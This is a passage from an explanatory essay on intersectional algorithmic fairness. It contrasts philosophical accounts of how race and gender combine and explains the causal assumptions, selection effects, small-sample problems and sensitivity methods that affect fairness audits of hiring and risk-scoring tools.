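In *Intersectionality as a Regulative Ideal*, Gasdaglis and Madva recall the writer bell hooks's criticism of *The Feminine Mystique*, Betty Friedan's 1963 book about housewives who wanted careers. More than a third of American women already had jobs, and hooks argued that Friedan had mistaken the situation of well-off white wives for that of all women. On this view, the expectations a man would face if he were turned into a woman depend on whether he is white or Black.

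In the running example, changing gender lowers the acceptance rate by 10 points for white applicants and 30 points for Black applicants. The interaction contrast of −20 is meant to measure the extra harm that the same change does to Black applicants. If changing gender is a different change for each group, the calculation is like comparing two hospitals that give different drugs under the same name. The difference between the drugs' effects doesn't show that the choice of hospital alters the effect of a drug.

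The four acceptance rates and the 40-point gap between white men and Black women would still be correct, but dividing that gap into a race penalty, a gender penalty and an interaction would no longer be meaningful. A name-swapping experiment doesn't fully avoid this problem. The experimenter can calculate a contrast from four sets of names, but attributing it to an interaction between race and gender assumes that swapping a white man's name for a white woman's makes the same change as swapping a Black man's name for a Black woman's.

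### Interaction or overlap?

The philosopher Robin Dembroff, in *The Metaphysics of Injustice*, applies a similar argument to whole social systems. Many social scientists treat patriarchy and white supremacy as separate systems that together produce misogynoir, the misogyny directed at Black women. Dembroff calls this view "intersection as interaction" and counts Bright, Malinsky and Thompson's causal diagrams as an example. If the systems interact, it must be possible in principle to change one without changing the other, like changing the type of milk in a mixture but not the other liquid.

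Dembroff thinks race and gender cannot be treated as separate causes because ideals of gender contain ideals of race, and vice versa. Under American slavery, for example, the children of a Black woman and a white man counted as Black, which gave enslavers a financial incentive to rape the women they enslaved. The rules of race therefore worked partly through gender.

Dembroff's alternative is intersection as overlap, in which one causal structure makes up both systems. Similarly, making coffee by hand each morning can be a way of both calming down and waking up. These are distinct processes with different goals, but they don't interact to produce the coffee, because they consist of the same actions. The philosopher Sally Haslanger has concluded that because racism and sexism are inseparable, there is only one unjust system. Dembroff holds that there are several, and that we can tell them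 apart by the ideals each tends to reproduce.

The best explanation of an injustice then depends on the comparison. Dembroff would emphasise white supremacy to explain why misogynoir affects Black women and not white women, patriarchy to explain why it affects Black women and not Black men, and the overlap of the two to explain why it affects only Black women. An auditor could similarly compare Black women's acceptance rate with each of the other three groups' rates. On the overlap view, these comparisons answer different questions and needn't add up to a total.

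Records alone can't show which view is right. Dembroff imagines Daniel, who gives out treats at a dog park and prefers large dogs among those with tiger stripes but small dogs among those without. Suppose the chances of a treat are 90 percent for large striped dogs, 60 percent for small striped dogs, 10 percent for large plain dogs and 40 percent for small plain dogs. The contrast is 90 − 60 − 10 + 40 = 60 points. A supporter of interaction would say this is because the effect of size depends on coat, while Dembroff's explanation is that Daniel's idea of a proper large dog already includes its coat.

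Dembroff also grants that Daniel could have held the same ideals about size but different ones about coats, and that patriarchy could end before white supremacy. These concessions help the case for treating race and gender as separate causes, because if the two sets of ideals can change separately, a modeller could represent each as a variable and ask what would happen if one of them changed. The modeller would then be intervening on a society's ideals instead of an applicant's identity.

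Bright, Malinsky and Thompson reply to sceptics that intersectional theorists already make causal claims. Gasdaglis and Madva give an example from Crenshaw, who described how fear of deportation deters undocumented women from reporting domestic violence. Some shelters also required women to speak English so that they could take part in therapy. We don't need to separate a woman's race from her gender to ask what would happen if a shelter dropped this rule. But Dembroff accepts causal claims too, and describes unjust systems as causal structures. Crenshaw's example shows that intersectional harm has causes, but it doesn't show that race and gender are two of them.

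### Starting with the combined category

Bernstein, in *The Metaphysics of Intersectionality*, proposes that the category "Black woman" explains the categories "Black" and "woman", not the other way around. We usually explain a combination by its parts. For example, someone is a tall, curly-haired person because she is tall and has curly hair. Bernstein reverses this, comparing the combined category to a circle and the separate ones to semicircles, which are arbitrary divisions of it. Norms about Black women's hair, for instance, help to explain wider norms about Black people and about women. Similarly, the acceptance rates and sizes of the combined groups determine the acceptance rate for women as a whole, but not the reverse.

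Bernstein considers interaction between race and gender too weak an account of intersectionality, because many theorists hold that social categories shape one another more deeply. But Bernstein also denies that the separate categories disappear into the combined one, since Black women are still women and Black. The novelist Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie described how hotel staff in Nigeria assume that a woman who arrives alone is a sex worker. Being Nigerian, being a woman and being a Nigerian woman would all help to explain such treatment, and Bernstein accepts that one event then has several overlapping causes.

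A structural causal model can't include race, gender and their combined category as separate variables, because changing the combined category would also require changing race, gender or both. The modeller must choose between the combined category and its parts. Bernstein's theory favours the combined category but still allows counterfactuals that change only one part. Bernstein says that a Black woman can coherently wonder what would have happened if she hadn't been a woman, with the rest of her identity held fixed.

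### One variable or two

Suppose a modeller replaces race and gender with one variable that has four values, one for each combined group. (Alvarez and Ruggieri's merged variable had only two, so it pooled three of the groups.) For predicting acceptance rates, the choice makes no difference. With two variables and a product term, the equation is

acceptance rate = 60 − 10R − 10G − 20R·G

A single variable would store the same information as the four rates 60, 50, 50 and 20. The models differ in which causal claims they can represent.

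| Can the model represent this? | Race and gender as two variables | One variable with four values |
|---|---|---|
| The effect of being a Black woman instead of a white man | Yes | Yes |
| The average effect of gender across races | Yes | Only with a rule for pairing groups of men and women |
| Gender as a cause when race is not one | Yes | No |
| A mediator that is legitimate for one attribute only | Yes | No |
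| A status in which race and gender can't change separately | No | Yes |
| Experience as part of what being a Black woman means | No | No |

As the last row shows, merging the attributes removes the need to separate race from gender, but both must still be separated from experience, so Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's original objection still applies.

A model can use separate variables for race and gender without assuming that either has the same effect on everybody. Gasdaglis and Madva cite US figures for 2013, when Black men earned about $75, white women $78 and Black women $64 for every $100 that white men earned. The gender gap was therefore $22 among white workers and $11 among Black workers. Researchers who found similar patterns concluded that there is no "pure" effect of race or gender on pay. A model can express this conclusion simply by including the product of the two variables. The conclusion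 is weaker than Dembroff's claim that the attributes can't change separately at all.

### A guide to inquiry

Gasdaglis and Madva argue that inseparability leads to implausible conclusions if we treat it as a general theory. If we can't understand gender apart from race, the same reasoning applies to class, religion, age and disability. Rich Black women and poor Black women would then have different genders. Even one person would have different genders over her life as her age, job and health changed.

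This would create practical problems for the people the theory is meant to help. Gasdaglis and Madva imagine 12 Asian American women who sue over race-based sexual harassment. Some are of Vietnamese descent and others of Chinese, and they differ in class and sexuality. If every difference changes the nature of the discrimination, the employer could argue that no two of the women suffered the same wrong. Bernstein partly avoids this problem by denying that the most specific category is always the most explanatory.

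Gasdaglis and Madva's solution is to treat intersectionality as a regulative ideal, Immanuel Kant's term for a principle that guides inquiry without describing what the world must be like. Under this ideal, researchers proceed as if social categories could always shape one another, and look for the differences that matter to injustice. They look both for divisions within a group and for what different groups share, so how far they divide people depends on the evidence.

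In an experiment by the sociologist David Pedulla, participants suggested starting salaries for fictitious job applicants whose names signalled race and whose student activities signalled sexuality. They recommended more for a straight white man than for a straight Black man or a gay white man, but not more than for a gay Black man. A study of race alone or sexuality alone could have missed this pattern. Pedulla could vary the two signals separately even if race and sexuality are not separate causes, so the experiment doesn't show that they are.

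Finding similarities between groups also requires causal information. In the running example, an analyst who looked only at acceptance rates might treat Black men and white women as one group, even though removing the tool's deductions would help the women but not the men.

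## What must be assumed to estimate these effects, and what if it is false?

We can tell which groups the tool's deductions affect in the running example only because we are given its equations. An auditor who has only the records must estimate the equations, and the estimates are reliable only under four assumptions.

| Assumption | Meaning in the hiring example | Can data check it? |
|---|---|---|
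| No unmeasured common causes | Nothing unrecorded affects both an applicant's race or gender and their experience or score | Not from records alone |
| Sequential ignorability | In addition, nothing unrecorded affects both experience and score | Not from records, and only partly by experiment |
| Positivity | Each group includes people at every level of experience | Yes, by counting |
| Right functional form | The equations contain the right terms, including products such as R·G | Partly, where there are people to compare |

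### Hidden common causes

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, proved that an analyst can calculate indirect effects from records if sequential ignorability holds. Let A be the attribute, M the mediator, Y the outcome and X the other recorded characteristics. M(a) is the value the mediator would take if the attribute were a, and Y(a′, m) is the outcome if the attribute were a′ and the mediator m. In the notation of *Causal Mediation and Sensitivity Analysis for Mixed-Scale Data* (2021), the assumption has two parts:

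{Y(a′, m), M(a)} ⊥ A, given X

Y(a′, m) ⊥ M(a), given A = a and X

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". The upper line rules out hidden common causes of the attribute and any variable that comes after it. The lower line means that, among people with the same attribute and the same X, those with more experience would not have scored differently from the rest if their experience had been equal.

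Randomly assigning the attribute would guarantee the upper line but not the lower one, as *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) points out. X must also include only variables that come before the attribute, which leaves very little to adjust for when the attribute is race or gender.

A hidden common cause of experience and score can change the conclusions without changing the records. Suppose U₁, which earns people experience, partly reflects the neighbourhood where they grew up, and the same neighbourhood improves the way they write an application. A year of experience is really worth only five points, and each unit of U₁ adds another five directly:

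S = 30 + 5X − 5R − 10G − 15R·G + 5U₁ + U₂

Every applicant has exactly the same experience and score as under the original equations. But Black women's average loss of 40 points relative to white men now consists of 30 points from the tool's scoring and 10 from experience, instead of 20 from each. Black men's loss of 10 points, which seemed to come entirely from experience, now consists of 5 from scoring and 5 from experience. An auditor who trusted the original equations would wrongly conclude that the tool never marks Black men down.

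The auditor could discover the mistake by changing the years of experience on otherwise identical applications and seeing that each year adds five points. This test is enough here because a year adds the same number of points for everyone. In general, the indirect effect depends on how much experience each person would have had in another group, and an experiment that assigns experience cannot show that.

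Adding attributes or mediators creates more pairs of variables that might share a hidden cause. Excluding pairs of attributes, there are five such pairs with two attributes, one mediator and one outcome, and 22 with four attributes, three mediators and one outcome. Some added attributes are also more likely than race or gender to share a hidden cause with a mediator or the outcome. For example, dangerous jobs can both cause a disability and give a person experience.

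Yang and colleagues acknowledge that sequential ignorability is a stronger assumption when there are more mediators, and that it can fail even if every variable is measured, when one mediator causes another. For example, if race affects education, and education affects both experience and the score, then education confounds the effect of experience on the score. The analyst cannot include education in X because it comes after race. One solution is to treat education and experience as a single group of mediators, but then the analyst cannot tell how much of the effect passes through experience alone.

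### Comparable people and the right equations

Estimating a direct effect means comparing people from different groups who have the same value of the mediator. In the running example, white applicants have two to 11 years of experience and Black women have zero to nine, so the 20 Black women with less than two years have no white counterparts. The auditor must leave them out or use the equations to guess how the tool would have scored a white man with no experience.

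Adding variables soon makes such gaps common. The 400 applicants fill 40 combinations of group and experience, with ten people in each. If the auditor also adjusts for five levels of education, there are 200 combinations, with an average of two people in each. A third protected attribute with two values, such as disability, lowers the average to one. Comparing only acceptance rates across the eight groups would still leave an average of 50 people in each.

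Analysts fill the gaps with equations, which also grow as attributes are added. An equation with every possible interaction needs four coefficients for two yes-or-no attributes and 32 for five, and each mediator needs its own equation. Yang and colleagues' standard equation includes products of two attributes but not of three or more, so five attributes need 16 coefficients instead of 32. It would miss a disadvantage specific to, say, disabled Black women. The auditor can test for a three-attribute term only if the records contain enough disabled Black women.

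### A shortlist that hides discrimination

Records can also mislead because of whom they include. Suppose 100 people from each of the four groups apply for a job, and half of each group is high-skilled and half low-skilled. The employer shortlists everyone except the low-skilled Black women. A panel then hires 80 percent of the high-skilled people and 40 percent of the low-skilled people from the other three groups, but only 60 percent of the high-skilled Black women.

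| | Black women | Each other group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Shortlisted | 50, all skilled | 100, half of them skilled |
| Hired | 30 | 60 |
| Hired, as a share of the shortlist | 60% | 60% |
| Hired, as a share of applicants | 30% | 60% |

An auditor who sees only the shortlist finds perfect demographic parity, although the employer discriminates at both stages. The Black women on the list are more skilled than everyone else, and the panel's bias exactly cancels this advantage. If the employer began shortlisting Black women fairly but didn't change the panel, 20 more of them would get jobs. The success rate of shortlisted Black women would fall to 50 percent, and the employer would seem to have become less fair.

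Records of all the applicants would expose the shortlisting but not the panel, whose hiring rates would still be equal. To detect the panel's bias, the auditor needs to know who is skilled. Comparing skilled people with skilled people gives 60 percent for Black women and 80 percent for the rest. (If skill determines who would do the job well, this is the equal-opportunity criterion, which requires no causal model.)

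To call the 20-point difference an effect of race and gender, the auditor needs a further assumption, which Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) call subset ignorability in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*. Here, it means that among shortlisted people with the same skill, nothing else that the panel considered differs between Black women and the others. This assumption would fail if the panel also read references that the auditor never saw, and Black women had weaker ones. The comparison also requires positivity, which means that there must be both Black women and others at each skill level compared. No low-skilled Black women reached the panel, so the auditor can't tell from the records how it would have treated them.

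Gaebler and colleagues study a prosecutor's office deciding whether to charge people after about 20,000 felony arrests. They argue that even if the arrests were discriminatory, researchers can still use the data to detect discrimination by prosecutors, as long as they ask only about the prosecutors' decisions.

*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) is more pessimistic. It shows that if police discriminate when choosing whom to investigate, the usual calculations can hide discrimination in what happens next. *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, a reply to Gaebler and colleagues, argues that subset ignorability can hold only if the bias from selection and the bias from omitted variables are equal and opposite. In the hiring example, both biases are zero once skill is recorded, so they don't have to cancel out. In practice, the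 assumption depends on whether the records contain everything the second decision-maker used, and police records often don't.

*Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force* estimates who is missing from arrest records in Chicago and Seattle by using differences in how readily officers make arrests. Black civilians made up 56 percent of the people arrested but about 49 percent of those police might have arrested. Correcting for this doubled the measured racial disparity in the use of force. A large employer could try something similar if some of its recruiters shortlisted nearly everyone.

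Statistical criteria also depend on assumptions, mainly that the records are accurate and cover the right people. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and Fishman, 2024) tested common parity measures on 14 standard datasets and found that even minor biases in the data can undermine the results.

### How uncertainty grows with each attribute

Even perfect records may contain too few people in some groups. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) uses US census data in which the smaller gender group has 9,216 members. Dividing people by nationality as well reduces the smallest group to 963, and adding race reduces it to five. Himmelreich and colleagues calculate that a European audit covering gender, ethnicity, nationality and three yes-or-no attributes could involve 2,592 groups, even without age.

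They set three requirements for any measure of intersectional fairness:

- Minimal justice: the standard must not be lower for some groups than for others. Kearns and colleagues' weighting by group size fails this test, because it tolerates larger gaps for smaller groups.
- Consistent conceptualization: the measure must apply its own idea of fairness without exceptions. Himmelreich and colleagues criticise a measure that aims at equality but allows severe discrimination if it affects few enough people.
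- Incentive compatibility: a company must not be able to improve its result by collecting less data or by making predictions it knows to be wrong.

Their own proposal calculates a range for the model's accuracy in each group. If the model is right about a share m of the n people in a group, the range is

m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

| People in the group | Correct predictions | Range for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
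| 1,000 | 800 | 78–82% |
| 100 | 80 | 73–87% |
| 20 | 16 | 65–95% |
| 5 | 4 | 51–109% |

An auditor who presumes that the model is fair uses the top of each range, and one who presumes that it is unfair uses the bottom. Using the bottom gives companies a reason to gather data, because a larger sample raises it. Using the top could in principle favour companies with less data, but in tests on standard datasets these scores generally rose as the researchers added data.

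The formula breaks down for very small groups. In the last row of the table, its range includes accuracies above 100 percent, which are impossible. The range also shrinks to zero width when every result is the same, as the interval in counterfactual situation testing does, so even the sceptical auditor would certify perfect accuracy if the model were right about all five people. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) criticises Himmelreich and colleagues for relying on large-sample formulas, and warns that intervals from repeatedly resampling the data are also unreliable for groups this small. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proposes a Bayesian test for such groups.

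Bayesian methods start from a prior expectation about each group's rate and revise it as data arrive. In the simplest version, which Foulds and colleagues use as a baseline, the analyst adds α imaginary people to each outcome:

smoothed acceptance rate = (number accepted + α) / (group size + 2α)

Suppose a tool rejects all five members of a small group and accepts 60 of 100 white men. The raw acceptance rates are 0 and 60 percent, so ε, the measure of differential fairness, is infinite. Smoothing with α = 1 changes the rates to 14 and 60 percent, which makes ε about 1.4. With α = 0.1, the smaller rate is 2 percent and ε is about 3.4. Smoothing makes ε finite, but for a group of five, its value depends largely on the analyst's choice of α.

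Foulds and colleagues also propose a model that uses data from larger groups to help estimate rates for smaller ones. It predicts each group's rate from its separate attributes, then lets the estimate differ more from that prediction as data on the group increase. With a tenth of the census training data, the model reduced the error in predicting new outcomes from 0.458 to 0.438. With all the data, the error fell only from 0.437 to 0.432, and the gains on COMPAS were even smaller.

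This kind of borrowing makes estimates more stable partly by assuming that the harm an intersectional audit looks for is small or absent. The initial prediction treats the attributes as having separate effects, so for a small group it assumes little or no interaction. In the running example, the model would use the rates for the other three groups to predict that 40 percent of Black women succeed. If the records contained only a handful of Black women, the estimate would stay near 40 percent, even though the true rate is 20 percent.

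Small groups are a bigger problem for causal methods. If the 400 applicants are a random sample, the 40-point gap between white men and Black women has a 95 percent margin of error of about 12 points. The interaction contrast is −20 points, give or take 19, so it is barely distinguishable from zero even before it is divided into direct and indirect parts.

### Reporting a range instead of a number

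An analyst who doubts an assumption can drop it and report the range of answers that remain possible. Suppose an auditor accepts that the four acceptance rates show the average effects of race and gender, but assumes nothing about how the same individual would fare in different groups. The tool accepts 60 percent of white men and rejects 80 percent of Black women. Of every 100 Black women, it therefore rejects between 40 and 60 whom it would have accepted if they had been white men.

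The range is much wider for the people the "but for" test misses, who would get the job only if both attributes changed. Between 0 and 50 in every 100 people could be in this group. If the auditor also assumes that being Black or a woman never helps anyone, the range narrows to 0 to 10. The original equations give 10, the top of that range.

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, automate this reasoning and allow for hidden common causes. Their method draws a causal diagram from the data and some background knowledge. It then generates thousands of models that fit the diagram and the data, calculates the effect in each, and reports the range that contains 95 percent of the results.

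They applied it to COMPAS, reducing every variable to two values and asking who received a risk score above 5 out of 10. The results in percentage points are:

| Comparison | Gap | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American and other defendants | 25 | 0 | 0 | 23 to 28 |
| Over 30 and under 30 | −20 | 3 to 45 | −11 to −4 | −26 to 32 |
| Men and women | 6 | 0 | −2 to 17 | −13 to 15 |

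(The direct effect is for the reverse change, such as making people over 30 younger, so the gap equals the spurious effect plus the indirect effect minus the direct effect.)

The result for race looks precise only because the diagram has no causal path from race to the score. The direct and indirect effects are zero by assumption, so the spurious effect must equal the whole gap, and its range reflects only the uncertainty in the gap. Someone who thinks police arrest Black people more readily would draw an arrow from race to prior arrests, as Yang and colleagues did, and the direct and indirect effects would no longer both be zero by assumption. Rho and colleagues conclude that COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness with respect to race, but they still regard the spurious effect as unfair.

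For age and sex, most of the ranges are too wide to support firm conclusions, and Rho and colleagues examined only one attribute at a time. Combinations of attributes would be harder to analyze because the hidden factors would need more possible states. In a model with four two-valued variables, each hidden factor needs 17 states, one more than the number of combinations of the recorded values. Replacing a two-valued attribute with the four combinations of race and gender would raise this to 33.

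### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Sensitivity analysis keeps an assumption but measures how much the answer changes if it is somewhat wrong. In the neighbourhood example, suppose the hidden factor adds k points for each unit of U₁, so that a year of experience is worth 10 − k points. The tool's direct penalty for Black women is then 20 + 2k points. An auditor who thinks that neighbourhoods explain at most half of the apparent value of experience can report a penalty of between 20 and 30 points. The whole range is above zero, which shows that the tool itself treats Black women worse.

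*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) derives ranges for direct, indirect and spurious effects when there may be hidden confounding. The analyst chooses a number, Γ, for the strength of that confounding, with Γ = 1 meaning none. At Γ = 2, if half the people belong to a group, a hidden trait can be up to a third more or less common among its members than if someone had assigned people to the group from outside. The method can also be used to train a model whose unfairness stays within a limit for any confounding up to the chosen strength. One of the paper's tests concerned predictions of prison sentences, where records often omit a defendant's housing and family background.

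Schröder and colleagues consider only hidden causes that affect the protected attribute, which excludes a cause that affects only experience and the score, as in the neighbourhood example. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019) covers hidden causes shared by variables other than the protected attribute, and calculates the largest violation of counterfactual fairness that a given amount of confounding could produce. In both methods, someone must still decide how much confounding is plausible.

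### Being fair under several models

*When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) shows that if experts disagree about the causal model, a company usually cannot make its decisions exactly fair under all of their models. In the far-fetched model described earlier, the unobserved factors work in reverse for Black women. The highest-scoring Black woman corresponds to the highest-scoring white man under the original equations, but to the lowest-scoring white man under the reversed model. A rule that was fair under both would have to treat those two men alike. With enough models, the only rule that is fair under all of them gives everyone the same decision.

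Russell and colleagues therefore allow small violations. If f is the prediction, they require

P(|f(actual) − f(counterfactual)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

for each person under every model on the list. Here ε is the largest change that counts as acceptable, and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. During training, the method adds a penalty for violations under each model. They chose not to average over the models because a prediction that is fair on average could be unfair under every one of them.

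The method was tested on predicting law-school grades and reoffending, with two causal models for each. Stricter limits made the predictions less accurate, as expected, but the reoffending predictions were still much better than giving everyone the same prediction. Both tests compared only Black and white people, so they don't show how the method handles combinations of protected attributes. An auditor could extend the method to combinations by including causal models with and without the product terms.

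A reviewer for the NeurIPS conference, which published the paper, objected that the method still needs a finite list of fully specified models, and that the hard part is knowing which models to include. If every model on the list omits the same confounder, satisfying the fairness criterion under all of them does not protect against the error from that omission.

### Working from a partly known diagram

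*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, UAI 2026) requires less detail. The user sorts the variables into clusters, such as medical results or physical tests, and an algorithm infers which clusters affect which. If the data can't determine the direction of a link, the algorithm leaves it undirected. The method doesn't require knowing how the variables within a cluster are related.

The method aims at interventional fairness. For any two combinations of protected attributes, a and a′, and any value x of the characteristics that are legitimate to use, the predictions must satisfy

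P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a), do(X = x)) = P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a′), do(X = x))

This requirement is on the middle rung of Pearl's ladder of causation, which concerns interventions. It compares what would happen to whole populations, so an analyst doesn't need to know how each individual would fare in another group. Kusner and colleagues rejected requirements of this kind because opposite injustices to different people can cancel out.

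The undirected edges in the causal graph leave several possible sets of confounders to adjust for. Chikahara calculates the unfairness under each set and trains the model to reduce the highest value. To save time when there are many intersectional groups, the method compares each group with the average of all groups instead of comparing every pair.

In a test that used gender and race together to predict income from census data, the method reduced measured unfairness from 0.030 to 0.014. Accuracy fell from 0.874 to 0.829, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two earlier methods that infer a diagram of individual variables reduced unfairness to 0.015 but were less accurate, at 0.812 and 0.764. The unfairness scores depend on causal diagrams from earlier papers, so errors in those diagrams would make the scores unreliable.

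Clusters make the diagram easier to infer, but positivity remains a problem. The method gives extra weight to people whose combination of attributes is rare among those with similar characteristics, so a few people in a small group can dominate the estimate. Chikahara also assumes no unrecorded confounders. If neighbourhood affects both experience and scores but is missing from the data, the algorithm can draw the wrong arrows between clusters, and every candidate list of confounders may be wrong.
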